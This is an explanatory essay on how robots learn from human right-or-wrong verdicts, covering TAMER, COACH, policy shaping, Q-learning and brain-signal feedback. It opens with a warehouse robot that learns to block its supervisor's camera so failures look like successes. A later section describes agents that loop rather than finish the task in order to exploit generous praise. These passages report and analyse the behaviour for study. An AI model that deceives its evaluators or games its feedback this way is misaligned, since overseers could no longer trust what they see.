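Suppose an intact mug is worth +1 and a broken one −1. If the warehouse robot packs in full view of the camera, 60% of the mugs survive, so an attempt is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If it packs with its arm in front of the camera, the position is awkward and only half the mugs survive, so the true average is 0. But the supervisor sees only a closed box and believes that 90% of such mugs are intact, so it values the attempt at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Training on these estimates teaches the robot to block the camera, even though it breaks more mugs that way.

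Right-or-wrong verdicts make the problem worse. A supervisor who thinks a hidden mug is probably intact will approve every hidden attempt, so the robot receives +1 for each instead of an average of 0.8. If the supervisor believed that fewer than 60% of the hidden mugs were intact, the incentive to hide them would disappear, because the perceived value of hidden packing would drop below 0.2 and packing in view would score higher.

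Lang and colleagues call this fault deceptive inflation. They define an attempt's overestimation error as its perceived value minus its true value, or zero if that is negative. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the truly best policy, it looks better to the evaluator and has a higher average overestimation error. For attempts in full view, the error is zero. For hidden attempts, it is 0.8 − (−1) = 1.8 when the mug breaks and zero when it survives, which averages 0.9.

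Too much suspicion causes a different fault, called overjustification. Suppose another robot packs out of view and 95% of its mugs survive, so an attempt is worth 0.9. A distrustful supervisor believes that only 60% survive and values the attempt at 0.2. If the robot reopens each box and tilts it towards the camera, the supervisor sees the true result, but the extra time lowers the attempt's value by 0.3. The supervisor now values the attempt correctly, at 0.6. Training will favour reopening the boxes because the supervisor rates it above plain packing, even though plain packing is worth more.

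Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always look the same to the evaluator, one of these faults must be present whenever such training prefers a worse policy to the best one. They also tested a method that takes the evaluator's limited view into account, using simulated software assistants that could hide error messages or produce needlessly long reports. The standard method didn't find the best policy in any of the four settings. The new method found it in three, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck.

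The remedy requires a good model of what the supervisor believes, and people's beliefs differ. It also can't recover information the supervisor never had. If padded and unpadded mugs look the same in a closed box, the robot can learn only what the supervisor thinks of a closed box on average, however many verdicts it collects. To learn what padding is worth, somebody has to open some boxes. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few evaluations based on a full view, which are harder to get, with many easier ones based on a partial view.

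### Foresight and hindsight

A supervisor who can see the whole packing table still can't see what will happen in the van. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in chatbots that advise shoppers. They trained one chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, when the rater had to predict how the purchase would turn out, and another on ratings given after a simulation had shown the outcome. An AI model gave these ratings in place of humans. They then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two chatbots for products that had to meet a given requirement, such as an 8K screen.

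Immediately after deciding, the two groups were about equally satisfied, with average ratings of 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on foresight and 3.69 for the one trained on hindsight. After the buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the foresight chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight chatbot's stayed about the same, at 3.71. The rates of regret were 64% with the foresight chatbot and 23% with the hindsight chatbot. The paper's explanation is that a chatbot can make people too optimistic about a purchase but cannot influence a simulated outcome produced separately from the conversation, even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate.

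A warehouse could apply the idea by simulating the van journey for each packed box and showing the supervisor whether the mug survived. This would also reveal a badly placed pan. But a single simulated journey brings back the problem of luck, since a badly packed mug may survive a smooth ride. The supervisor could judge the packing more fairly after seeing how many of 100 simulated journeys ended with a broken mug. However, a physical robot's work may be harder to simulate than a purchase, because a small error about friction or weight can change whether the simulated mug breaks.

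### Making the robot easier to judge

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish legible from predictable motion. A predictable movement is the one an observer expects if they already know the robot's goal. A legible movement lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out from the first part of the path. The two can conflict. If box 7 stands just to the left of box 8, the direct path to box 7 leaves the supervisor in doubt until the last moment, whereas an exaggerated swing to the left shows early which box the robot is heading for. The supervisor knows where the mug should go but not where the robot is taking it, and so needs legible motion.

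*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that exaggeration works only up to a limit, beyond which it confused inexperienced observers and made them less confident that they knew what the robot intended. Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), also showed that the same mathematics can produce deceptive movements.

It is less clear whether legible motion improves verdicts. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), people controlled a robot jointly with a program that inferred their goal. Legible motion reduced their effort by 27%, because they could see sooner that the program had inferred the goal correctly, but the task took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. In the coloured-shapes study, legible motion did not significantly improve people's predictions of whether the robot would succeed, though with only ten people in each condition, the study may have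 missed a modest effect. A legible path to the right hole also does not show whether the arm will put the shape down two centimetres to one side.

Displaying the robot's plan is more direct. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026), 210 people watched short videos of a four-legged robot and predicted what it would do next. With no signal, about 14% of the answers were right. Body movements such as leaning raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, spoken announcements to 82% and written ones to 88%. The researchers note that online videos may exaggerate the benefit of explicit signals, which can be harder to notice in a noisy or crowded place.

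In the warehouse, the supervisor's screen could display "blue mug to box 8", and the supervisor could object before the arm moved. But the plan shows only what the robot is trying to do, so it will still be correct if the gripper misses the mug.

Another camera helps show what the robot actually did. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) tested an automated judge on 180 attempts by real robots to stack blocks, fold a T-shirt or clear a desk. The judge was right on 83.9% of them from one view and 92.8% from several, which cut its errors by more than half. The gain came largely from moments when something blocked the main view. A person would probably benefit too, but would have to look at every extra picture, and a remote supervisor would need more bandwidth to receive them. Sending the extra view only when it is needed may reduce both burdens. *INSPECT* (2026) describes a system that learns which changes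 of viewpoint resolve what the first view left unclear.

Replay is useful for events that are too quick to judge at full speed. *RoboJev* (2026), which presents an automated judge of robot videos, warns that a judge who sees only occasional frames can miss a brief contact or a spill. A supervisor who watches the grip again at half speed is less likely to miss them, but replay can't show the far side of the mug if no camera recorded it. Replay also takes time, so it suits verdicts meant for training better than verdicts meant to stop the arm. Asking for reasons may also help. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) reports that people compared robot videos more accurately when they had to justify their choice in writing. The requirement was meant to make them pay attention, and it makes each answer much longer than a verdict.

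If the supervisor still cannot see enough to judge, they need a third answer, "cannot tell", like the "not sure" option in *FRESH*. Christiano and colleagues let people say they could not compare two clips, and left those pairs out of the data.

In the mug example, scoring "cannot tell" as 0 means the robot no longer gains by blocking the camera, since packing in view averages 0.2. But if the robot were clumsier and only 40% of the mugs it packed in view survived, packing in view would average −0.2, and the robot would again score higher by blocking the camera. It would be safer to treat "cannot tell" as a request for another view and withhold the reward until somebody has checked the box.

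A third answer also helps only if the judge recognises that the evidence is insufficient. When Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 automated judges on videos of real robots, none signalled that the decisive view was missing. People may do better, since they can see that an arm is blocking the box, but they can also be unaware of how little they know. In Cohen and colleagues' study, participants who received no signal rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7, although only about one in seven of their answers was right. Those who saw body movements were right three times as often and slightly less confident.

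### Whether judging is easier than doing

The second premise is that judging demands less of a person than controlling. It usually rests on the idea that people can recognise a good result they could not produce. OpenAI's example is a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for the same task, and it produced a less elegant backflip. Steering the robot's joints by hand would presumably have been harder than either.

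A backflip is easy to judge because the result is visible within seconds and everyone knows what a backflip looks like. The only difficulty is in performing it. Packing a mug is similar if the only question is whether the mug went into the right box.

The argument is weaker when the hard part is deciding what to do. In the arm task on the panel, a user who can correctly judge each of the four possible moves can find a right one by considering them in turn. That user knows enough to control the arm, so judging only saves the work of sending the command. The same is true of any short list of options. But when seven joints move many times a second, nobody could go through all the possibilities, so recognising a good movement is easier than finding one.

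Some judgements need the same expertise as the task itself. Suppose the robot puts two cleaning products into one box. A supervisor who doesn't know that they produce a poisonous gas when mixed will approve the packing, and more cameras or slower replays would not help. OpenAI acknowledges that its method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct, and that people who don't understand a task may give less helpful feedback.

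Grasping lies in between. Popular Science describes an experiment at Oregon State University in which internet users rated from 1 to 5 how secure possible grasps looked in photographs. A robot that learned from these ratings did only slightly worse than one that learned by picking up real objects. So untrained people can judge many grasps by eye. But in *Data-efficient learning of object-centric grasp preferences*, Fleytoux, Ma and colleagues (2021) point out that for many objects, an image is not enough to choose a grasp, even if it includes depth. A mug with a freshly glued handle looks like any other mug, so a supervisor would have to know about the glue to judge a grasp on the handle.

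Judging can also be difficult when it requires no expertise. For *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people gave feedback in real time on programs playing three computer games, including bowling and hide-and-seek. They often gave very different feedback on nearly identical stretches of play. Some may have reacted late or changed their standards as the program improved, so the result doesn't prove that they couldn't tell good play from bad. The volunteers who watched the robot arm pass a wine glass were much more consistent, but they judged one short movement at a time and watched for only one danger.

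## How much a yes-or-no judgement tells the robot

Even a supervisor who sees everything and judges correctly gives the robot only one of two answers. Information theory measures the information in an answer in bits. A perfect answer carries one bit if "right" and "wrong" were equally likely beforehand, because it halves the number of possibilities. Four perfect answers to well-chosen questions can therefore single out one of 16 positions, which is enough for the 13 on the arm's panel.

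In practice, some answers reach the robot wrong. In the arm task, the program that read the user's verdicts from brain signals was correct 74.3% of the time on average. If it misreads both verdicts equally often, each answer carries at most

1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p) bits,

where p is the share of answers it reads correctly. This gives one bit if p is 1 and nothing if p is 0.5, when the answers are no better than coin tosses. At 74.3% it gives about 0.18 bits. Misreading a quarter of the answers therefore costs the robot more than four-fifths of the information, because it doesn't know which quarter to ignore.

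The arm moves every 3.25 seconds on average, so it receives about 3.3 bits a minute. Identifying one of 13 positions requires log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits, so the arm needs at least about 21 answers, which take 68 seconds. If the answers were only 55% accurate, it would need more than 500 of them, which would take nearly half an hour.

Real robots usually get less information from each answer than this, partly because the two verdicts are rarely equally likely. Once the arm makes 80% of its moves correctly, an answer read with the same accuracy carries only about 0.12 bits. Even perfect answers carry less information as a robot improves. If it gets 2 of every 100 moves wrong, each "wrong" carries 5.6 bits, but each "right" carries only 0.03 bits because the robot could have guessed it. The average is 0.14 bits per answer.

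The program may also misread one verdict more often than the other, and Iturrate and colleagues report the two accuracies separately for each user. Uneven mistakes can give the robot more information at the same average accuracy. If the program recognised every "right" but only 48.6% of the "wrongs", its average accuracy would still be 74.3% when both are equally common, but each answer would carry 0.30 bits. To benefit, the robot would have to know about the imbalance, so that it could fully trust every "wrong" the program reported.

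The minimum of 21 answers also assumes that each answer settles the most useful question possible, but the user can only judge the move the arm has just made. If the user rejects a move to the left from the centre, a program that took the layout into account could rule out every target on the left. The arm's program keeps a separate score for each position, so the rejection doesn't affect the scores for neighbouring positions. Iturrate and colleagues suggest that a robot could store a policy for each target and use the answers to choose among them, which would waste less of the information in each answer.

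### Two options or four

When a robot has only two options, it learns as much from "wrong" as from "right". If a cursor can only go left or right and the user rejects left, it should go right.

When only one of four moves is right, an approval identifies it and gives the robot two bits of information. A rejection leaves three candidates and gives only 0.42 bits. If every answer is correct, a robot that tries the moves in turn needs 2.25 answers on average to find the right one. The panel is sometimes easier, because two moves are right when the target lies diagonally from the arm.

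The number of options grows quickly with the number of joints. If each of seven joints can turn one way, turn the other way or stay still, there are 2,187 combinations, and a rejection rules out only one. If the robot could repeatedly ask which half of the remaining combinations contained the right one, it would need only eleven or twelve correct answers. But the supervisor judges individual movements, so the robot has to carry out one movement and wait for a verdict. It can learn faster if its program assumes that similar movements deserve similar verdicts. Rejecting one pass close to a glass then counts against all close passes.

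### From verdicts to scores

The arm's program turns verdicts into scores by a method called Q-learning. After each verdict it updates the score Q of the move that the arm has just made:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The reward r is +1 or −1, s′ is the position the arm has reached, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest score of any move from there. The learning rate α sets how much each update changes the score, and the discount γ sets how much the next position counts. Iturrate and colleagues set α to 0.1 and γ to 0.4.

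Suppose all scores are still zero when the arm moves up from the centre and the user approves. The score for moving up becomes 0 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0) = 0.1. Later the arm returns to the centre, moves up again and receives another approval. By then the best move from the upper position also has a score of 0.1, so the score for moving up rises to 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.04 − 0.1) = 0.194. The third time, the program misreads the user's approval as a rejection, and the score falls to 0.194 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.04 − 0.194) = 0.079. This is still higher than the scores of the moves the arm hasn't tried from the centre, which remain zero.

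If the arm always chose the move with the highest score, it might repeat the first approved move and never learn about the others. It therefore starts by choosing every move at random, and the program gradually lowers the share of random choices to 20%.

The discount also lets later verdicts count towards a move's score. In the earlier vase example, a supervisor who judges by straight-line distance rejects all four first moves. Moving up earns −1, but the next three moves bring the arm closer to the target and earn +1 each. If reaching the target ends the attempt, the score for moving up settles at −1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064, or about −0.38. Moving left settles at about −0.66, and hitting the vase scores lower still. The arm can therefore learn to go round the vase even though the supervisor judged the first step wrong.

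### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Random mistakes matter less as the robot collects more answers about the same move. If each answer is correct 74.3% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the majority of five answers is correct about 89% of the time, and the majority of 11 about 96%. This is why Iturrate and colleagues can claim that reading the verdicts only has to be more accurate than chance.

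But repetition takes time. With 13 positions and up to four moves at each, collecting five answers about every move could take as many as 260 moves, but a session has only 100. The arm can manage with fewer because it needs reliable scores only along the routes it uses.

Asking the user again doesn't correct a mistake that has a lasting cause. Suppose the user sits at an angle to the panel and so misjudges one move 80% of the time. The majority of five answers about this move will be wrong 94% of the time, and the majority of 11 about 99% of the time. A consistent mistake looks the same as a firm opinion, so somebody has to compare the answers with something else, such as verdicts the user gives from a better seat.

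### A verdict as something to predict

What a robot learns from a verdict also depends on how its program interprets the verdict. Q-learning treats it as a reward. According to *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), researchers first used people's criticism this way, but later found that treating it as information about the policy was more efficient.

Knox and Stone proposed a different use in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). Their method, TAMER, learns to predict the person's answers. A function ĥ(s, a) estimates what the person would say about action a in situation s. When the real answer H arrives, the program moves its estimate towards it:

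new ĥ(s, a) = ĥ(s, a) + α × [H − ĥ(s, a)]

The robot then chooses the action with the highest predicted answer. If 74.3% of the answers are correct, the estimate settles near 0.743 − 0.257 = 0.49 for a right move and near −0.49 for a wrong one. The person can eventually stop answering, because the robot can use its predictions instead. If TAMER uses a more general function than a table of scores, it can also predict answers in situations that resemble earlier ones.

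As Poole and Lee explain, this is the same as setting the discount to zero. TAMER relies on the person to think ahead. It would fail at the vase if the supervisor judged by straight-line distance, but succeed if the supervisor counted the remaining moves and approved the detour.

Predicting answers can also cause a robot to unlearn good behaviour. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, trained a small wheeled robot with TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. They gave many quick rewards for staying, which the program added together. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed, and the trainer rewarded it once. This single reward was smaller than the program had predicted, so the program lowered its estimate for staying below its estimate for driving, and the robot drove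 forward. The problem comes from adding rewards together. If every approval counts as +1, predictions in a table that starts at zero never exceed +1, so another approval cannot lower them.

### A verdict as a comparison with current behaviour

TAMER assumes that an action should get the same judgement whatever the robot has done before. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking online workers to train a virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. For the first two rounds, each person watched one of three dogs: a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog that took an unnecessarily long way round, or a good dog that took the best path. In the third round, every dog took the long way round. People rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50.

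People who had watched the bad dog gave the first step of the third round an average of +9.8, while those who had watched the alright dog gave it −18.3 and those who had watched the good dog gave it −10.8. So on average, people praised the step only when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour.

The experiment only partly supports MacGlashan and colleagues' conclusion that people's answers resemble the advantage, which compares an action with the robot's current behaviour. If people judged only by comparison, an alright dog that repeated itself should have received about zero, and a good dog that got worse should have received the most blame. Instead, the alright dog had the lowest average, although the difference between these two groups was not statistically reliable. People may also use a fixed standard, such as whether the path was the shortest.

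Their method, COACH, uses the person's answer f in place of the advantage:

new θ = θ + α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, π(a | s) is the probability that the robot chooses action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. An approval moves θ in this direction, and a rejection moves it in the opposite direction. Suppose α is 1 and the robot chooses each of four moves with a probability of 25%. In a common type of policy, which converts a preference score for each move into a probability, approving one move raises its probability to about 48%. Rejecting it lowers its probability to about 11% and raises each of the others to about 30%, since a rejection doesn't show which of them is right.

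If the person gives no answer, COACH leaves the policy as it is. This suits trainers who praise a new behaviour at first and stop once the robot has learned it. A Q-learning program that recorded silence as a reward of zero could gradually lower its score for that behaviour.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if the person's feedback equals the advantage. A right-or-wrong judgement gives at most the sign of the advantage, so the proof doesn't cover it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) limits feedback to −1, 0 and 1, and describes it as only a guide to the direction of change.

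With COACH, MacGlashan and colleagues taught the wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball or moving back and forth between two objects, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but not the two that combined several skills. One of the researchers, rather than an ordinary user, did the training, and the team had designed the image features by hand. Besides +1 and −1, the trainer had a +4 button for especially good behaviour.

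### A verdict as evidence about the best action

A third method, policy shaping, treats each verdict as evidence about whether an action is the best one. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) proposed it in *Policy Shaping*, which describes human feedback as direct labels on the policy. The method counts how often the person has called an action right or wrong and allows for mistakes.

Suppose a person's answers are correct with probability C, and the robot begins with even odds that an action is right. By Bayes' rule, each "right" multiplies these odds by C / (1 − C), and each "wrong" divides them by the same number. If Δ is the number of "rights" minus the number of "wrongs", the probability that the action is right is

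C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If C is 74.3%, each "right" multiplies the odds that a move is right by about 2.9. Starting from even odds, three more "rights" than "wrongs" raise them to about 24 to 1, a probability of about 96%. If the robot knows that exactly one of four moves is right, each move starts with a probability of 25%, and the same feedback on one of them raises its probability to about 89%.

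The formula uses only the difference between the numbers of "rights" and "wrongs", so ten "rights" and seven "wrongs" count the same as three "rights" and no "wrongs". That is sensible if the mistakes are independent. The robot also needs a realistic value for C. If the answers are correct only 60% of the time, the 96% should be 77%, so a robot that uses 96% will be too confident.

One referee, whose report NeurIPS published, objected that calculating with the counts turns the labels back into values. But a Q-learning score combines the quality of a move with what comes after it, whereas a probability of 96% measures only how sure the robot is that the move is right. The robot can use this certainty to decide how much to rely on the person's advice.

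Policy shaping suits a supervisor with a fixed standard, such as whether a move brings the arm closer to the target. It works less well with people who compare the robot's actions with its earlier ones, as many did with the virtual dog. If someone approves a mediocre path ten times because the robot used to do worse, and then starts rejecting it, policy shaping needs ten rejections to return to even odds, whereas COACH responds to each rejection as it comes.

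### Deciding which action an answer concerns

All of these methods must match each answer to an action. MacGlashan and colleagues report that a person's feedback usually comes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event. That delay causes no confusion if the arm moves every few seconds. But their wheeled robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had made 6 to 24 more choices by the time an answer arrived.

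TAMER can divide an answer among the recent actions according to how likely the person is to have meant each one. Suppose a robot takes half a second for each action, and the program assumes that every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely. An answer that arrives 2.1 seconds after the robot starts must concern what it did between 1.3 and 1.9 seconds. A third of this period falls in the robot's third action and two-thirds in its fourth, so the program divides the answer between them in these proportions.

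COACH instead assumes a fixed delay (0.2 seconds for the wheeled robot) and keeps a fading record of earlier actions, called an eligibility trace. For ordinary answers, an action's weight fell by 5% with each new choice, so it halved in less than half a second. For the +4 button, it took almost four minutes to halve, so one press could reward a whole sequence of behaviour.

The right delay depends on both the person and the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* used a delay of just over a second, whereas the original COACH used 0.2 seconds. Poole and Lee report that Deep TAMER, a version of TAMER with a neural network, learned a bowling game well when it treated all delays between 0.28 and 4 seconds as equally likely, but did much worse under another assumption. A program that assumes too short a delay will systematically apply judgements to the action after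 the one the person meant.

The program can also apply a judgement to the wrong action when a mistake takes time to show. If a mug falls because of a poor grip three seconds earlier, and the supervisor promptly answers "wrong", the program may apply that judgement to the movement the arm was making when the mug fell. Correcting for reaction time cannot fix this, so the program has to learn which earlier actions tend to lead to a fall.

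### More praise than blame

Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal found that people also tend to praise robots more than they blame them. Poole and Lee report this finding and warn that robots can exploit the tendency.

Suppose the arm is next to the target and the session ends when it gets there. Each approval earns the arm 1 and each disapproval earns it −1. The supervisor approves every move towards the target but also approves 60% of moves away from it, so a move away earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the discount is 0.9, moving away and back forever is worth (0.2 + 0.9) / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.8, while finishing is worth only 1, so the arm learns not to finish. If the supervisor judged every move correctly, each move away would earn −1 and the loop would be worth less than zero. With the discount of 0.4 that Iturrate and colleagues used, the arm learns to finish even when 60% of moves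 away are approved, because the loop is worth only about 0.7.

TAMER avoids such loops by ignoring future rewards, but this also keeps it from planning ahead. Poole and Lee describe a later version that looked further ahead. It coped better when the layout of a simulated world changed, but it also began to exploit people's praise. The researchers solved the problem by making the task continue after the robot reached its goal, so that finishing no longer cut off its rewards.

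For COACH, extra praise does less harm if it is the same for every action. MacGlashan and colleagues show that adding an amount that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. Praise that favours certain actions, such as those that look clever, can still mislead the robot.

A program that treats verdicts as evidence can correct for a supervisor's generosity if it has the supervisor's approval rates for right and wrong actions. Suppose a supervisor approves 95% of right actions and 60% of wrong ones. A "right" verdict then multiplies the odds that the action was right by only 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, while a "wrong" verdict divides them by 0.40 / 0.05, or 8. One rejection therefore outweighs four approvals. Somebody has to check a sample of the supervisor's verdicts to estimate these rates.

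### One label for a whole attempt

Recent robots learn from even less frequent judgements, with one label for an attempt that may last several minutes. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a large model trained to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of two robot arms. The arms folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso. People judged each attempt on several measures of quality, and the researchers combined these into one label of success or failure.

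The program converts this label into a reward for every step. Each step earns −1, except the last, which earns 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large fixed negative reward if it failed. A second model, the value function, learns from many attempts to predict the sum of the remaining rewards. In a successful attempt, this sum is minus the number of steps left. If attempts usually fail after the robot has crumpled a sleeve, the predicted value drops when the sleeve crumples, even though nobody has marked that moment as a mistake.

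The advantage of an action is the change in predicted value over the next 50 steps, minus 50 for the steps taken. Suppose the value function predicts −400, then −320 after 50 steps. The robot has taken 50 steps and come 80 steps closer to finishing, so the advantage is +30. If the second prediction is −420 instead, the advantage is −70. The program marks an action as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which the researchers generally set so that about 40% of the robot's own data qualified. They then trained the policy on both good and bad actions, each with its mark, and prompted it for positive actions when the robot was working.

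People supplied far more than these labels. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, and the researchers added demonstrations of each task. The arms have 12 joints and two grippers and receive commands 50 times a second. A 200-second demonstration can therefore contain about 140,000 numbers, while a success label for the same attempt contains at most one bit. People also reset the scene between attempts and, for most tasks, took over by remote control to correct the robot's mistakes.

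The clearest test of labels without corrections was folding T-shirts and shorts. Over two rounds of 300 attempts each, the number of successful folds per hour rose by 50%. Most of the gain came from speed, because the robot already succeeded almost every time before these rounds. The labels recorded which attempts had succeeded, but the incentive to work faster came from a penalty for each step, which needs no human judgement.

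Larger improvements involved corrections as well as labels. On varied laundry and espresso, the robot more than doubled its successful attempts per hour and roughly halved its failures. The laundry data included 450 attempts without corrections and 287 with them, and the espresso data included 414 without and 429 with. In another test, the robot learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up and succeeded 97% of the time. The paper's main text describes this as learning without corrections, but its appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same test, so the result is weak evidence of what labels can do alone.

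For a robot that can already do most of the task, these results support the third premise, that a verdict carries enough information to guide the machine. They don't show that success labels could have taught it to fold laundry from scratch. A label can only favour something the robot has tried, and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robot explores little, relying on random variation and human corrections to find new solutions. They count every corrective movement as positive, which assumes that the person always corrects well. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts the method to humanoid robots in shops, does the same so that the robot learns to recover from mistakes.

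## Reading the judgement from brain signals

In the arm task, a program infers the user's verdict on each move by looking for an error-related potential (ErrP) in the brain's response. The robot therefore receives only the program's reading of that response, which may differ from what the user would say if asked.

### How a computer detects an ErrP

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages on the scalp produced by large groups of nerve cells working together. Chavarriaga and colleagues trace research on error-related potentials (ErrPs) to the early 1990s, when scientists recorded EEG from people who had to press keys quickly. After a wrong key press, the voltage over the front and middle of the head dipped within about 50 to 100 milliseconds and then rose. The dip probably comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region between the two halves of the brain that helps people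 monitor their actions. Later experiments found similar responses when people learned that a choice had turned out badly and when they watched somebody else make a mistake.

An ErrP measures only a few millionths of a volt, so blinks, muscle tension and unrelated brain activity can hide it. Researchers make it visible by averaging many recordings. Averaging 100 of them shrinks unrelated activity to about a tenth, while the response to the error keeps its size. In the arm task, the average response to wrong moves minus the average response to right ones had a positive peak about 300 milliseconds after the arm began to move and a negative peak at about 500 milliseconds.

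A robot that needs a verdict on every move can't wait for 100 recordings, so the program has to recognise the response in a single one. The program that Iturrate and colleagues used keeps only slow waves of 1 to 10 cycles per second. From eight electrodes, it takes the voltages between 200 and 800 milliseconds after the movement starts, which gives 312 numbers. After some processing, it selects the features that best separate right moves from wrong ones, 36 on average, and adds them up with different weights:

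score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₆x₃₆ + b

The x's are the features, the w's are their weights and b is a constant. A score above zero counts as "wrong", and any other score counts as "right".

The program learns the weights from examples during calibration, when the robot moves towards and away from a target given to both the user and the program. Each user needs a separate calibration because the responses vary. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues compared published ErrPs and found different peaks at different times, even in similar tasks.

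### When the machine makes the mistake

The early experiments were about people's own mistakes. In *You Are Wrong!*, Ferrez and Millán examined whether a machine's mistake also evokes an ErrP. Three volunteers pretended to steer a robot to the left or right side of a room. Whenever "GO" appeared on a screen, they pressed the left or right key, and a bar grew one step towards that side. In one step out of five, chosen at random, the program extended the bar the wrong way. The volunteers used keys so that any mistake would come from the machine rather than from a misread brain signal.

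The wrong steps evoked a negative peak after about 270 milliseconds, except in one volunteer, and a positive peak between 350 and 450 milliseconds. A program recognised 79.9% of the wrong steps and 82.4% of the right ones in recordings it had not learned from.

These volunteers gave commands, whereas a supervisor only watches. Chavarriaga and colleagues report a similar but weaker response in people who watched a cursor move by itself.

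### Undoing an action or teaching a policy

A machine can use an ErrP to undo one action or to change its policy. Misreading the signal has a different effect in each case.

Suppose a brain interface gets 80 of every 100 commands right, and a second program detects ErrPs with the accuracy that Ferrez and Millán measured. If the machine shows each command on a screen and cancels it when an ErrP follows, it will cancel 16 of the 20 wrong commands, but also 14 of the 80 right ones. Of the 70 commands it carries out, 94% will be right. The user has to repeat the other 30, nearly half of which were right the first time.

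If there are only two possible commands, the machine could instead switch to the other one. This would correct 16 wrong commands but spoil 14 right ones, so the number of right commands would rise only from 80 to 82. For the volunteer whose signals were hardest to read, it would fall to 75.

In a 2017 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues used ErrPs in this second way with a robot called Baxter. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues write that the system switched the arm's movement to the other possible direction, and they count it among the systems that correct an action rather than learn from it.

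Timing also limits what a machine can undo. The simulated arm in the experiments by Iturrate and colleagues takes about half a second to move between positions, but the program needs 0.8 seconds of brain signal to classify the user's judgement, so the arm has already moved by then. It can return to its previous position, but that wouldn't undo effects such as a spilled drink. Showing the user the command before the arm moves avoids this problem, but the user is then judging a plan instead of an action.

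When the machine uses ErrPs to teach a policy, a misread verdict shifts a score only slightly, and later verdicts can correct it. The user may not notice the error, but will notice at once if a misread verdict makes the machine undo a correct command. Chavarriaga and colleagues mention a test of a brain-controlled speller in which some users preferred no automatic correction, even though the program detected their ErrPs well. The researchers expect teaching to work with less accurate readings than undoing commands, provided the machine performs acceptably from the start.

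### Twelve people teach a cursor and two arms

The arm task was the last of three experiments in which Iturrate and colleagues had people teach a device using only brain signals. Twelve able-bodied volunteers did all three experiments on separate days. They first taught a cursor that moved along a row of nine squares, then a simulated arm, and finally the real arm.

Each day began with calibration. The volunteer watched about 350 movements, of which 20% were wrong, so the program had about 70 examples of errors to learn from. Calibration took 25 minutes on average and 45 at most. The device then started with a random policy and made 100 moves for each target while the volunteer judged it live. Whenever the device reached the target, the program moved it at least two positions away.

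| | Cursor | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts read correctly | 73.8% | 72.5% | 74.3% |
| Targets reached in 100 moves | 12.4 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| The same for targets not used in calibration | not tested | 14.4 | 12.5 |
| The same when moving at random | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Moves needed after learning, compared with the shortest route | 1.2 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| Workload rating | 28 | 42 | 47 |

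The devices reached targets about five times as often as they would have by chance, which shows that they learned from the verdicts. But results differed widely between people, and for one volunteer the program read verdicts on the simulated arm no better than chance. Even after learning, the arms took about twice as many moves as necessary. Two likely reasons are that the program misread some verdicts and that 20% of moves remained random.

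The new targets test whether the program was reading verdicts or something else, such as eye movements. During calibration of the arms, the target was always at the top or bottom of the panel. If the program had only learned to recognise vertical eye movements, it should have failed with targets on the left or right, but it did just as well. Iturrate and colleagues also checked whether the program could tell directions apart when the verdict was the same, and its accuracy was at chance.

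Only the ability to read judgements carried over to new targets. The arm's policy was reset after every 100 moves, so it had to learn each target from the beginning. The moves for all four targets took about 22 minutes in total, slightly less than the average calibration.

The workload ratings come from NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate from 0 to 100 how demanding a task is. Nine other people, similar in age to the 12 volunteers, filled it in. Iturrate and colleagues reported no condition in which people controlled the arm directly, so the ratings can't show that judging is easier than controlling. The average rating rose from 28 for the cursor to 47 for the real arm, although users only had to judge right or wrong in both, which suggests that a short answer doesn't guarantee an easy task. But with only nine raters, who differed widely, some of the rise may be due to chance.

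### Learning to read the signal during the task

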